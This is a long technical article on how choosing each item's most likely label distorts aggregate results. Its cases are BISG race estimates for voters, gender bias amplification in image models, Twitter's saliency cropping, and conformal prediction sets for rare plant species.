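The next table shows how the rules performed on the North Carolina voters. Accuracy is the share of labels that match the race the voter stated, and the gap is the difference between the racial shares in the labels and those the voters stated.

| Rule | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Top choice | 0.844 | 0.150 |
| 80 per cent threshold | 0.928 (of the 68% who get a label) | 0.352 |
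| Sampling | 0.776 | 0.074 |
| Joint assignment, statewide totals | 0.841 | 0.074 |
| Joint assignment, county totals | 0.834 | 0.074 |
| Compromise, γ = 0.9 | 0.846 | 0.079 |

The 80 per cent threshold looks the most accurate only because it leaves out the hard cases. When the unlabelled third is counted, it labels 63 per cent of voters correctly, against 84 per cent for the top choice. It also has the worst gap, because Black voters make up 8 per cent of those it labels instead of 22.7 per cent. The block example shows why. A Johnson is labelled Black only on a block that is more than about 57 per cent Black, and white only on one that is less than about 8 per cent Black. Johnsons on any block in between get no label.

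Sampling and joint assignment both halve the gap, but sampling adds roughly 430,000 wrong labels and joint assignment adds only about 20,000. Joint assignment adds fewer because it changes a label only when the two most likely labels are close in probability, whereas sampling sometimes gives an unlikely label to a voter whose race is nearly certain.

The gap that remains after joint assignment comes entirely from the model's probabilities, because the method matches the number of labels for each race to the sum of those probabilities. When Dong and colleagues instead matched the labels to the shares calculated from voters' self-reported race, the gap disappeared and accuracy stayed at 0.841.

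The compromise rule is slightly more accurate than always picking the most likely answer, which should be impossible if the model's probabilities were right. But the model underestimates how many voters are Black, so giving some close cases to the minority corrects part of its error.

### Distortion between counties

The labels also misstate where in the state minority voters live. In many areas of North Carolina, almost every voter is labelled "white" when only the most likely race is used, and the distortion is largest in mostly white counties. The 80 per cent threshold has the same effect. People with the same name get different labels depending on their neighbours, as with the Johnsons on their two blocks.

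Part of this distortion arises before anyone chooses a label. Greengard and Gelman built a version of BISG from Florida's own voter file, so its inputs were exact and only the independence assumption could cause errors. The summed probabilities still undercounted Hispanic voters in 88 per cent of counties, and by at least a quarter in nearly half of them.

The supplementary material to Dong and colleagues' study shows how labelling each voter with only their most likely race can distort turnout estimates. Political scientists had found that estimates based on these labels put turnout among Black voters below 10 per cent in the richest neighbourhoods, but figures based on stated race show no such collapse. The analysts calculate turnout by dividing the number of voters labelled Black by the known number of Black adult citizens in each income bracket. In richer and whiter neighbourhoods, many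 Black voters are labelled white, so they are missing from the count of voters but still included in the number of citizens. Adding up probabilities from an improved model almost exactly reproduced the true pattern.

Matching the statewide totals does not solve the county problem and can make it worse, because most of the additional minority labels may go to counties where those groups already live. Matching each county's total solves it but lowers accuracy by one percentage point compared with the top choice. However, joint assignment matches totals only for the subgroups that the analyst specifies in advance. Sampling gets the average right for every subgroup whose probabilities are right. An analyst who later wants to compare Black and white owners of a certain type of car, for example, might therefore prefer sampled labels despite their extra errors.

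### Two theorems

The first theorem limits the distortion that the top choice can cause. Let bias(y) be the share of top-choice labels that are y, minus the average probability that the model gives to y. Let q(Y, X) be the probability that the model gives to a person's true group. For any calibrated model:

bias(y) ≤ E[1 − q(Y, X)]

The right-hand side is the model's expected error, which is the average probability it assigns to wrong answers. It also equals the share of wrong labels that sampling would produce.

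Dong and colleagues prove this by finding the worst case, a model that is certain about some people and gives each of K groups a probability of 1/K for the rest. If all ties go to the same group, that group gets everyone in the uncertain share, c, although only c/K belong to it. The excess is c × (K − 1)/K, which equals the model's expected error. They then show that any calibrated model can be turned into a model of this kind, step by step, without reducing the excess or increasing the error.

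A shorter proof uses the fact that the sum of the squared probabilities never exceeds the largest one. Each person labeled y adds 1 minus their largest probability to the excess, and everyone else can only reduce it, so the excess is at most the average of 1 minus the largest probability. That average is at most the average of 1 minus the sum of squares, which is the expected error for a calibrated model. By the same steps, no group can lose more than the expected error, because a person not labeled y has a probability of at most 1 minus their largest probability on y. This limit on losses is tighter than the study's.

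The limit can be far from the actual distortion. In North Carolina the expected error was 0.224, and the top choice raised the white share by only 4.5 percentage points above the summed probabilities. (The theorem does not strictly apply there, since the probabilities were not calibrated.)

The second theorem is the source of joint assignment's advantage over rules that look at one person at a time, provided that the probabilities are as good as they can be. It gives a rule D this expected score, where fit is minus the gap:

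O(D) = γ × accuracy(D) + (1 − γ) × fit(D)

When γ is 1, choosing the most likely label is best. For every γ between 0 and 1, some joint rule achieves the highest possible score, but no one-at-a-time rule does. The theorem requires only that the target include at least one person from the group that is most likely overall.

The proof shows that any rule that labels voters one at a time, other than choosing the most likely label, makes an avoidable mistake on some batch of voters. Sampling, for example, will sometimes label a voter with a 30 per cent probability of being Black as Black and one with a 60 per cent probability as white. Swapping the two labels would raise the expected accuracy without changing the totals.

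Suppose a fixed-threshold rule labels people "Black" if their probability of being Black is at least 40 per cent. Occasionally, everyone in a batch will fall between 40 and 50 per cent, and the rule will label them all "Black". If the target includes at least one white person, switching one label to "white" improves both expected accuracy and fit to the target. A joint rule that makes this switch and otherwise copies the threshold rule is therefore better on average.

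With thousands of voters, such a batch will practically never occur, so this argument does not show that joint assignment is noticeably better than a well-placed threshold. Results from the classifier that Dong and colleagues trained to imitate joint assignment suggest that the difference is small. The classifier labels each voter separately, yet its accuracy was also 0.841 and its labels almost exactly matched the model's totals. In the five-voter example, a threshold of 47 per cent would work equally well. The practical gain comes from setting the threshold by the totals, instead of leaving it at 50 per cent or drawing labels at random.

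### Giving someone a less likely label

Joint assignment, by design, gives some people a label that is probably wrong. It labels Voter 2 "Black" although "white" is more likely. In North Carolina, it raised the share of non-Black voters labelled "Black" from 4.1 to 5.7 per cent, or by about 79,000 people. But it also lowered the share of Black voters not labelled "Black" from 42.3 to 35.9 per cent, so about 93,000 more of them had the right label.

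This trade-off is reasonable for leaflets. It is harder to defend if the label affects how an official or a company treats someone, since a correct state total doesn't help a person with the wrong label. The labels can also be arbitrary. All the Johnsons on one block have the same probability of being Black, so if the target requires labeling some of them Black, the data don't show which ones. But choosing the most likely label isn't a safe basis for decisions about individuals either, because it mislabels more than four in ten Black voters. For high-stakes analyses, Dong and colleagues expect that researchers will have to collect self-reported race.

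### When the target is wrong

Joint assignment reproduces whatever totals it is given. The supplementary material repeats the North Carolina test with three public models from Greengard and Gelman's research. Two are versions of BISG, one using inputs from the voter file and the other from the census. The third uses raking, which rescales the probabilities until their totals match known figures.

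| Model | Top choice: accuracy | Top choice: gap | Joint assignment: accuracy | Joint assignment: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BISG, voter-file inputs | 0.774 | 0.210 | 0.751 | 0.061 |
| BISG, census inputs | 0.769 | 0.053 | 0.739 | 0.118 |
| Raking | 0.768 | 0.082 | 0.730 | 0.144 |

For two of the three models, joint assignment made the fit to voters' stated race worse. Those models gave "white" too little probability. Choosing the most likely label favours the largest group, which happened to cancel this error, whereas joint assignment preserved it. Accuracy also fell by two to four percentage points, a larger loss than in the commercial file.

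Reliable outside totals would solve this problem, but they can be hard to find. Greengard and Gelman raked their model to a national survey of voters, but the survey's racial shares differ noticeably from those in North Carolina's voter file. Analysts can check these totals against voters' stated race in the few states that record it, but not elsewhere.

### When nobody needs the labels

If the aim is a count, adding up the probabilities avoids the loss caused by choosing only the most likely label, and Dong and colleagues recommend it wherever possible. Comparing groups is harder. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which a bank approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood and rejects everyone in a poor one. The rich neighbourhood has 70 people from group a and 30 from group b, and the poor one has 30 from a and 70 from b. The true approval rates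 are 70 per cent for a and 30 per cent for b, a gap of 40 points.

Choosing the most likely label puts everyone in the rich neighbourhood in group a and everyone in the poor one in group b, so the gap appears to be 100 points. Matching the overall totals would change nothing, because they are already right, with 100 people in each group. Counting each person towards both groups in proportion to their probabilities gives the correct gap of 40 points. Everyone in the rich neighbourhood then counts as 0.7 of an a and 0.3 of a b.

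Weighting fails if the groups have different outcomes within a neighbourhood. In another of the study's examples, the bank approves 70 per cent of a and 80 per cent of b in the rich neighbourhood, and 20 per cent of a and 30 per cent of b in the poor one. The true gap is 10 points in favour of a. Weighting gives about 18 points because it applies the same approval rate to both groups within each neighbourhood. This is still much closer than the 46 points that the labels give.

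Estimates usually understate racial disparities. In *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023), the share of North Carolina voters registered as Democrats is 54.6 points higher among Black voters than among white voters, but the most popular BISG-based estimate of the gap is 24.1 points. Black voters are more likely to be Democrats than white voters with the same surname and neighbourhood, and averaging the two groups together hides this difference.

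McCartan and colleagues propose a method called BIRDiE, which assumes that surname is unrelated to party among people of the same race and area. Suppose two surnames are equally common. Among people with the first, 90 per cent are Black and 75 per cent are Democrats, and among people with the second, 10 per cent are Black and 35 per cent are Democrats. An 80-point difference in race then accounts for a 40-point difference in party, so the full gap between Black and white voters must be 50 points. Weighting would give 32. On the real data, BIRDiE's estimate was 48.5 points, much closer to the true 54.6.

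The assumption that a surname reflects a voter's own race often fails for married women, whose surnames may reflect their husbands' race. Dasanaike tested this on 38 million voters with a version of BISG that also uses first names. The top choice was right for 55.2 per cent of Asian women and 64.8 per cent of Asian men. Among Hispanic women in North Carolina who had changed their surname and shared it with a partner of another race, it was right for only 10.9 per cent. Using their earlier surname raised the share to 50.6 per cent.

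Women who take the surname of a husband of another race can be misclassified, and they differ politically from others of their race, so the errors do not average out. BIRDiE's estimate of the gender gap in party registration among Asian voters was nearly double the actual gap. Leaving out the married surname removes much of this bias from the group estimates, but it makes the inferred race of individual women less accurate, because most women marry someone of their own race.

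## Gender labels on photographs and Twitter's automatic crop

Choosing the most likely label for each photograph can distort an association, such as the one between women and cooking, just as choosing the most likely race for each voter distorts a count.

### Cooking in the data and in the predictions

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, trained a model to describe photographs from the imSitu collection by naming the activity and filling in its roles, such as the tool and the person acting. The person cooking was a man in 33 per cent of the training photographs of cooking, but in only 16 per cent of the model's descriptions of new cooking photographs.

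The model scores whole combinations of labels and outputs the one with the highest score, so it can use one label as a clue to another. If the activity is cooking, the model is more likely to label a blurred object in someone's hand a spatula and a blurred person a woman.

The survey *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) credits Zhao and colleagues with the term "bias amplification" for a skew in a model's outputs that is larger than the skew in its training data. For each activity, they take the majority gender in the training data and subtract its share there from its share in the predictions. For cooking, that is 84 per cent minus 67 per cent, or 0.17. The overall score is the average of these differences across activities.

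Across 212 activities, the skew grew by an average of 0.050 on the photographs set aside for development, and by 0.072 for activities in which one gender made up over 70 per cent of the training examples. Fewer than half of the activities became more skewed, but the increases outweighed the decreases. Some activities became more skewed toward women and others toward men. Men were 40 per cent of the people serving in the training data but 12 per cent in the predictions, while their share of the people tuning something rose from 88 to 100 per cent. The figures for single activities are rough because the development set has only about 50 photographs per activity.

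A second test used COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday objects. Zhao and colleagues took the person's gender from the captions and studied 66 objects that often appear with people. The average amplification was 0.036. The model's predictions linked knives, forks and spoons with women more strongly than the training data did, and keyboards and computer mice more strongly with men.

### A toy model of amplification

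Taori and Hashimoto (2023), in *Data Feedback Loops*, use a small example to show that choosing the most likely answer is enough to produce this effect. In a set of photographs of female healthcare workers, two thirds are nurses and the rest are doctors, but the photographs contain no clue to which is which. The most accurate rule labels every woman a nurse, so nurses make up 67 per cent of the women but 100 per cent of the labels.

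Real photographs usually contain some clues to a person's gender. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model is given 200 photographs of cooking, 134 of women and 66 of men. In half of them the person's gender is clear, and the model gets it right. In the other half the person is too blurred or far away, so the model has only the activity to go by and gives "woman" a probability of 67 per cent.

| | Labelled "woman" | Labelled "man" | Expected right labels |
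|---|---|---|---|
| True numbers | 134 | 66 | |
| Top choice | 167 | 33 | 167 of 200 |
| Sampling (on average) | 134 | 66 | about 156 of 200 |

Choosing the most likely label for each photograph identifies 16.5 per cent of the cooks as men, almost exactly the share that Zhao and colleagues found. The match does not prove that their model worked this way, but it shows that a figure like theirs can arise even when the probabilities are correct. Joint assignment would do no better than sampling here because the 100 unclear photographs all have the same probability, like the Johnsons on one block.

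### Correcting the whole batch, or one threshold

Zhao and colleagues kept the trained model but changed how it chose labels. For each activity, they required the share of men across the whole batch of predictions to stay within five percentage points of the share in the training data. This is a form of joint assignment, and its target comes from the training data, so it works only if the new photographs resemble those in the training data.

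Solving for all the photographs at once would be slow, so the researchers used a method called Lagrangian relaxation. The program first gives each photograph its highest-scoring label and then checks the totals. If it has labeled too many cooks as women, it puts a small penalty on the combination of "cooking" and "woman", labels every photograph again and repeats this up to 100 times. Each photograph still gets its highest-scoring label, but with the penalties included. In effect, the method finds a separate threshold for each activity.

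| Task | Amplification before | Amplification after | Recognition score before | Recognition score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activities (imSitu) | 0.042 | 0.025 | 24.14% | 24.01% |
| Objects (COCO) | 0.040 | 0.021 | 45.40% | 45.38% |

On the final test photographs, the men's share of the cooks rose only from 16 to 20 per cent, and 102 of the 212 activities still missed their target range, down from 149. The loss of accuracy looks negligible, but the score for activities covers every role in the photograph, so a wrong gender has only a small effect on it.

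A simpler correction worked better on COCO. In *Directional Bias Amplification*, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) found that the model labelled 75.6 per cent of the people in the photographs as men, when the true share was 71.2 per cent. They moved the threshold for "man" until the model predicted the right share on a separate set of photographs. This cut the measured amplification on the test photographs from 0.040 to 0.001.

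This is strong evidence that the decision rule caused most of the average amplification in that test. The result probably would not carry over to imSitu. In COCO, 87 per cent of the objects appear more often with men than with women, so a general bias towards predicting "man" counts as amplification for nearly every object, and a single threshold can remove it. In imSitu, the predictions shift towards women for cooking and towards men for tuning, so a threshold that corrected one would make the other worse. Even on COCO, the average can be near zero because some objects' skews grew while others' shrank by similar amounts.

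### A measure with a direction

Wang and Russakovsky also found faults in the measure. Men appear in 56 per cent of the COCO photographs that show an oven, so the 2017 measure associates ovens with men. But the collection has about 2.5 times as many men as women, so men are under-represented next to ovens. The trained model lowered the men's share of oven photographs by ten percentage points, which exaggerated the association between women and ovens, yet the 2017 measure counted this as a reduction in bias.

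Their replacement first asks whether a gender and an object appear together more often than they would if the two were unrelated. It then produces two separate numbers. One records how far the person's gender distorts the prediction of the object. For a pair that appears together unusually often, such as women and ovens, it is:

P(model predicts an oven, given a woman) − P(oven is there, given a woman)

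The measure reverses the sign for pairs that appear together unusually rarely, and averages over all pairs. The other number swaps the roles and measures how far the object distorts the prediction of gender.

Men made up 70 per cent of the people pictured with keyboards in the data, but 83 per cent in the model's predictions. Comparing the predictions with the true labels showed that the rise came from mistakes in guessing gender. The model found too few keyboards in photographs of men, but it labelled 78 per cent of the people who were actually pictured with keyboards as men. Software that writes "person" in its captions instead of guessing gender cannot make this error.

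Another experiment by Wang and Russakovsky fits the toy model. They trained models on the original photographs, on versions with a rough mask over each person, and on versions with the person fully covered. As the models saw less of the person, they relied more on the objects, and the amplification in their gender labels rose from 0.027 to 0.043 to 0.049. The last two figures are too close to distinguish reliably. *DPA* (2024) proposes a newer measure that separates the two directions but uses a second model to learn how well one label predicts the other.

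A score of zero means only that the outputs are as skewed as the reference, not that the model is fair. The choice of reference can reverse the result. Wang and Russakovsky asked a language model to fill in pronouns in sentences about occupations. The same outputs had an amplification score of 0.137 when compared with equal shares of "he" and "she", and −0.125 when compared with American labour statistics.

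### What training adds

The toy model assumes correct probabilities, but training can also distort them. Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) tested this with artificial groups in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*. They divided standard image collections into two classes and turned some of the pictures into negatives, more often in one class than in the other. Whether a picture was a negative stood in for gender. It was unrelated to the picture's content, but the uneven split made it a useful clue to the class.

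When the two classes contained equal shares of negatives, the models showed no amplification. When the shares were partially skewed, the models amplified the skew, most strongly early in training. The network learned the easy clue first, and its accuracy on pictures that went against the pattern stayed very low for some time. Amplification then declined as the network learned to recognise the content. Very small networks amplified the skew more because they kept relying on the easy clue. Very large networks also amplified it somewhat more than medium-sized ones, possibly because they were overconfident. Beyond a certain point, more training data reduced amplification.

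Hall and colleagues then swapped the roles, so that the network had to recognise negatives and the content became the misleading clue. This time the skew shrank early in training. In a further experiment they blended two pictures, one showing the class and the other the group, and varied how visible each was. Amplification appeared once the group was easier to see than the class. The toy model also implies this, since the activity there is easy to see and the gender often isn't.

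The toy model wrongly implies that amplification is greatest when the majority is slight, because it assigns all the unclear photographs to the majority, even one of 51 per cent. Zhao and colleagues and Hall and colleagues both found that amplification generally grew with the skew in the data. The evidence in real photographs varies in strength, so a slight majority decides only the cases that are almost evenly balanced, and a larger one decides more. In one of the harder collections that Hall and colleagues used, amplification peaked at a smaller skew, as this explanation would suggest.

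*When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) explains mathematically why a network learns the minority last. Training adjusts the network step by step to reduce the sum of the majority's error and the minority's. If the minority is tiny, its error barely affects the direction of each step. Training therefore heads towards what the paper calls a "stereotypical" solution, the one it would reach if the minority did not exist. The solution that serves both groups lies close by, but the remaining error is so small that training moves towards it very slowly.

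Bachoc and colleagues measured the delay by counting how many passes through the data a network needed to reach 90 per cent accuracy overall, and how many more it needed to reach 90 per cent on the minority. In one test they kept 50 pictures of one class and 5,000 of each of the other nine. The smallest network needed 450 per cent more training for the rare class to catch up, and the largest needed 145 per cent more. In American census data where high-income women made up 3 per cent of the records, the delay was 416 per cent. The researchers advise using larger networks and training them for longer.

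Neither study separates the effect of incomplete training from the effect of choosing only the most likely label. Hall and colleagues also checked how overconfident their models were, but they measured amplification only in the predicted labels. Bachoc and colleagues tracked accuracy and error, mostly on the training data. A half-trained network gives the minority too little probability, and choosing the top label then drops the minority altogether. Longer training addresses the first problem, but with only the top label kept, a fully calibrated model would still label every cook whose gender is unclear in the picture "woman".

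### Networks that reproduce the right shares

Some networks do not behave as this account predicts. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, took 50,000 small pictures labelled "animal" or "object" and relabelled 30 per cent of the cats as objects. They trained a network until it made no errors on these pictures, so it had also learned the wrong labels, and then gave it new pictures.

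The most accurate rule would label every cat an animal, because 70 per cent of the cats in the training data have that label. The network labelled roughly 30 per cent of the new cats as objects but rarely did so for other animals. The training labels didn't identify which pictures were cats. The network gave its top choice for each picture, with no random draws, yet the overall result looked like sampling.

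A much simpler method, which gives each new picture the label of the most similar training picture, behaves in the same way. The closest match to a new cat is usually another cat, which has a 30 per cent chance of carrying the wrong label. Nakkiran and Bansal proved that this method reproduces the shares under fairly mild conditions, and they suspect that networks that fit their data exactly work in a similar, local way. Such a network is almost certain of its answer even where the evidence is mixed, so its probabilities are not calibrated for single pictures. The argument that the top choice erases common minorities assumes calibrated probabilities, so it does not apply to such a network.

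The effect also occurs without deliberately wrong labels. AlexNet, an older network that chooses among 1,000 categories, was right only 56.5 per cent of the time. It often picked the wrong dogs as terriers, but it labelled 20.9 per cent of all dogs as terriers, close to the true share of 22.4 per cent.

Nakkiran and Bansal also found that networks did not reproduce the shares if training ended early, because they had not yet fitted the unusual labels. Many networks combined by a vote did not reproduce them either. If each network acts like one random draw, the vote picks the most likely label. To reproduce the shares, a network must be able to recognise the group in question. The imSitu models often failed to identify the activity, which may explain why they amplified bias, though none of these studies tests this directly.

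Matching the shares leads to more errors, as sampling does. The network that labelled 30 per cent of cats as objects made far more mistakes about cats than a network that labelled them all as animals.

### Training a model on its own labels

Amplification can compound if a model's labels become training data for its successor, as when people post automatically tagged photographs and a developer later collects them from the internet. In the example with the nurses, if a collection that is 67 per cent nurses doubles in size and the model tags every new photograph "nurse", the share labelled "nurse" rises to 83 per cent. If the model had sampled its tags, the share would have stayed at 67 per cent.

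Taori and Hashimoto show when this process settles down. Suppose that each new model is more skewed than its training data by d percentage points, and that in the long run models supply a fraction w of those data and people supply the rest. If the models end up with an excess skew of x, the data contain an excess of w × x, and the next model adds d. The process is stable when x = w × x + d, which gives:

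x = d / (1 − w)

The long-run excess is twice that of a single model when models supply half of the labels, and five times that of a single model when they supply 80 per cent. Taori and Hashimoto prove that the excess cannot exceed these multiples, provided d does not grow as the data accumulate.

They then simulated the process, starting with 50,000 human labels and adding 5,000 new labels in each round. In one test, dogs made up half of a collection of small pictures. The network behaved like the ones Nakkiran and Bansal studied, so d was small. Over 90 rounds, the predicted share of dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points when models supplied 80 per cent of the new labels, and by 0.3 points when they supplied half. Accuracy improved meanwhile because the collection was growing.

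The imSitu photographs gave a very different result. In mostly female activities, women made up 70 per cent of the people in the data but 90 per cent in the first model's predictions. After 16 rounds they made up 97 per cent when models supplied most of the new labels, and still 95 per cent when humans supplied half. Mostly male activities became more male. The formula gives no useful limit here, because even doubling the initial 20-point excess would take the share past 100 per cent.

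The same contrast appeared in text when Taori and Hashimoto repeatedly retrained GPT-2, a small language model, on its own sentence endings. One version used beam search, which keeps the few most probable partial sentences at each step and so stays close to the top choice. Another drew each word at random from the more probable ones. The researchers counted quotation marks because the repetitive passages tended to contain many of them. The average rose from 2.5 to 5.7 per text with beam search, but only from 0.4 to 0.6 with random draws.

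As a remedy, they deliberately overtrained the beam-search model until it nearly memorised its data, the point at which networks tend to reproduce the right shares. The average number of quotation marks then ended at 0.8, but the writing became less coherent and the model copied its training text more than twice as often. The simulation also assumes that people post every output. In practice people choose what to post, which could weaken or strengthen the drift.

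### How Twitter cropped photographs

Twitter used to show a cropped preview of photographs that did not fit the space on the screen. A model trained on records of where people look scored a grid of points in each picture for "saliency", meaning how likely each point was to draw the eye. The software placed the crop around the highest-scoring point, or in the centre if the scores were nearly the same on the left and right. Some other cropping systems use all of the scores instead of only the highest.

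In September 2020, Twitter users posted examples of previews that showed a light-skinned person and cut out a dark-skinned one. Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, who worked at Twitter, investigated the complaint in *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021). They collected photographs of celebrities in four groups: Black women, Black men, white women and white men. For each of the six pairings of groups, they placed 10,000 random pairs of photographs side by side and recorded which person had the most salient point.

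The model favoured women over men and, less strongly, white people over Black people. The contrast was largest between white women and Black men, where the highest-scoring point fell on the white woman in 63.5 per cent of pairs, compared with the 50 per cent expected under equal treatment. The margin of error was about one percentage point, but it accounts only for the random pairing, not for the small number of photographs. Each of the 213 photographs of white women appeared dozens of times in every comparison.

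The gender gap persisted when Yee and colleagues scored each photograph separately and compared the highest scores. The racial gap shrank among women and reversed among men, favouring Black men. The model therefore responded to the combined picture and not only to each face. The researchers speculate that lighter skin stood out against the mostly dark backgrounds. A Twitter user's informal test with faces on a white background had found a preference for Black faces.

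Users had also complained that the software cropped to women's bodies. In samples of 100 photographs of each gender, no more than three crops missed the head. Those that did usually centred on something like the number on a sports shirt, and this happened to men as well as women.

### What "argmax bias" means

Yee and colleagues argue that relying on a single point makes such disparities worse, an effect they call "argmax bias". In a group photograph, several faces often have almost the same score. If one face scores 0.51 and another 0.49, the crop goes to the first face every time, no matter who uploads the picture. A few pictures are shared far more than the rest, so one small difference in score can decide which face millions of people see.

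The loss here differs from the one in the voter files because Black men still appeared in the previews overall. They won more than a third of their comparisons with white women, but they were missing from every preview of the photographs in which they lost. Accuracy could justify the rule for voters, who each had a true race, but it can't here because a picture of two people has no correct crop.

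The study did not measure how much of the disparity argmax bias caused, leaving that to later work. All its comparisons used the highest score, so there is no sampled crop to compare with. Some of the disparity must come from the scores themselves, because if they favoured no group, taking the highest would not favour one on average either.

### Dropping the crop

Yee and colleagues compared several replacements.

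| Method | Who chooses | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Crop around the top point | Software | Tiny differences in score decide every preview |
| Sample a point in proportion to its score | Software | The same picture gets unpredictable crops, some of them poor |
| Use the average position of the salient points | Software | The crop may centre on the gap between two people |
| Offer the user a few of the top points | User, from a short list | It takes effort, and the list may contain no good option |
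| Let the user pick any point | User | Every picture needs a decision |
| Do not crop | Nobody | Very long or wide pictures become tiny or need padding |

The second and third methods address argmax bias, but the study recommended neither. It concluded that equal rates would not solve the problem, because the meaning of a crop depends on its context. Cropping a Black person out of a photograph of software engineers sends a different message from cropping the same person out of a photograph of criminals, but a test of average rates would count the two as equal. The study recommended replacing saliency cropping with a method that gives users more control, and ideally showing the original picture.

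Twitter promised in October 2020 to rely less on its automatic cropping software. It tested uncropped previews with a small group of users in March 2021 and introduced them for everyone that May, explaining that how to crop an image is "a decision best made by people".

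## Identifying rare plants with sets of candidate species

Plant identification apps divide the work between software and user. Someone who photographs a flower with the phone app Pl@ntNet gets a list of candidate species and picks the one that matches.

### Thousands of species, few photographs

Researchers often test such systems on Pl@ntNet-300K, a public collection of 306,146 photographs of 1,081 species. According to *FGDCC* (2025), about 80 per cent of the species account for only 11 per cent of the pictures. Another common test, iNaturalist-2018, covers 8,142 species of plants, animals and other organisms. Both include only a small share of the world's plant species. *Overview of PlantCLEF 2023* (2025) describes a set of web pictures that covers around 57,000 plant species, averaging about 19 pictures per species.

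Models do badly on rare species. Kasa, Lowe and Taylor (2026), in *Using Set Learning to Improve Set-Valued Classifiers on Long-tailed Data*, trained four networks on Pl@ntNet-300K in the usual way and averaged their accuracy over species, giving rare and common species equal weight. The top choice was right 40.7 per cent of the time, and the five most probable species included the true one 67.6 per cent of the time.

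Some of these errors would remain even with perfect probabilities, because species in the same genus can look almost identical. If two orchids are indistinguishable in a photo of their leaves, the most likely answer is always the more common one. Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, warn of a vicious cycle when users simply confirm the app's suggestion, because photos of the rare orchid then enter the training data under the common one's name.

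### Building a prediction set

A prediction set is an output that lists several possible answers instead of one. The simplest version always lists the five most probable species, which is too many for a sharp picture of a sunflower and may be too few for a blurred grass. Split conformal prediction lets the length vary and lets the developer choose the coverage, the share of cases in which the set contains the true answer. It has four steps:

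1. Set aside some labelled photographs that the model did not train on. These are the calibration data.
2. Give each one a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true species. A high score means that the model thought the true species unlikely.
3. Sort the n scores from low to high and take the one at rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold. Here α is the error rate that the developer accepts, and the brackets mean "round up".
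4. For a new photograph, list every species whose score, 1 minus its probability, is no higher than the threshold.

Suppose ten calibration photographs have scores of 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.35, 0.48, 0.62 and 0.91. For a new photograph, the model gives four species probabilities of 0.55, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05.

| Target coverage | Rank | Threshold | Lowest probability that gets listed | Set for the new photograph |
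|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | ⌈11 × 0.8⌉ = 9 | 0.62 | 0.38 | The first species |
| 90% | ⌈11 × 0.9⌉ = 10 | 0.91 | 0.09 | The first three species |
| 95% | ⌈11 × 0.95⌉ = 11 | None | 0 | Every species |

The last row has no threshold because the threshold would be the eleventh score, and there are only ten photographs. Ten are too few to support a 95 per cent guarantee, so the only safe set is the complete list of species.

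The method works because the new photograph's own score is equally likely to fall anywhere among the other ten. At a target of 90 per cent, the set misses the true species only if the new score is the highest of the eleven, which happens one time in eleven. Coverage is therefore 10/11, or about 91 per cent. In general:

P(the true species is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

This guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, since a poor model produces longer sets. But it requires the new photographs to come from the same source as the calibration data, so a threshold chosen using pictures from France carries no guarantee in Brazil. The guarantee is also an average over all the photographs users might take.

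### How 90 per cent coverage can miss most species

That average depends mostly on common species. In Pl@ntNet-300K, a system that always listed the right species for photographs of the most common fifth of species, and never for the rest, would have about 89 per cent coverage. To reach 90 per cent, it would need to list the right species for only one in eleven photographs of the rarer plants.

When Ding and colleagues applied the standard method with a 90 per cent target, the sets contained the true species 90.7 per cent of the time and averaged only 1.57 species. But when this success rate was calculated for each species and then averaged, it was 52.5 per cent, and 421 of the 1,081 species were in the set for half of their photographs or fewer.

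The counts of poorly covered species are rough because about 69 per cent of the species have fewer than ten test photographs. A species with a single test photograph can only have a coverage of 0 or 100 per cent. The averages are more reliable, since Ding and colleagues found similar averages when they limited the data to the 330 species with enough photographs to measure each one's coverage properly.

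### The price of a guarantee for every species

One fix is to run the method separately for each species, with its own calibration photographs and threshold. This guarantees 90 per cent coverage for every species, however rare, but it produced sets with an average of 780 species on Pl@ntNet-300K and 7,430 on iNaturalist-2018.

For a 90 per cent target, a species needs at least nine calibration photographs to have a threshold. With eight, the quantile formula calls for rank ⌈9 × 0.9⌉ = 9, which doesn't exist. *Predicted Class Correction* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) reports that the median species has three calibration photographs in Pl@ntNet-300K and two in iNaturalist-2018, because model training uses up most of the pictures. Any species without a threshold goes into every set, so a user who photographs a daisy gets hundreds of rare plants on the list.

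### Adjusting for rarity

Ding and colleagues propose two compromises. The first changes the score. For a photograph x, it lists species y if

p(y | x) / p(y) ≥ t

where p(y | x) is the model's probability for the species, p(y) is the species' share of the training photographs and t is the threshold. They prove that, with exact probabilities, no other rule with the same average set size has higher coverage averaged over species.

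Listing a species adds its probability p(y | x) to the expected number of correct lists. When all species count equally, each photograph of a rare species gets more weight, in proportion to 1/p(y). The value of listing a species is therefore p(y | x)/p(y), and the species with the highest values should be listed first. A species with a probability of 60 per cent and a 2 per cent share of the photographs has a ratio of 30. One with a probability of 2 per cent and a 0.01 per cent share has a ratio of 200, so it is listed first. The set can therefore leave out the most likely species. Calibrating the threshold t in the usual way keeps overall coverage at 90 per cent, so such omissions can't be frequent, but common species do lose coverage as rare ones gain it.

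The second compromise gives each species a weighted average of the threshold for all species and its own. If a species has too few photographs to set its own threshold, that threshold is 1, the highest possible score. Moving a little weight to the overall threshold makes the sets much shorter. In the example, the overall threshold is 0.91, so putting 99 per cent of the weight on a rare species' own threshold of 1 gives 0.9991. The species then needs a probability of at least 0.0009 to be listed, which excludes the hundreds of species to which the model assigns a probability of practically zero. The guaranteed coverage falls from 90 to 80 per cent, but the actual coverage in the experiments stayed at about 90 per cent.

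| Method (Pl@ntNet-300K, 90% target) | Average set size | Overall coverage | Coverage averaged over species | Species covered half the time or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold for all species | 1.57 | 90.7% | 52.5% | 39% |
| Score adjusted for rarity | 2.57 | 90.2% | 75.5% | 17% |
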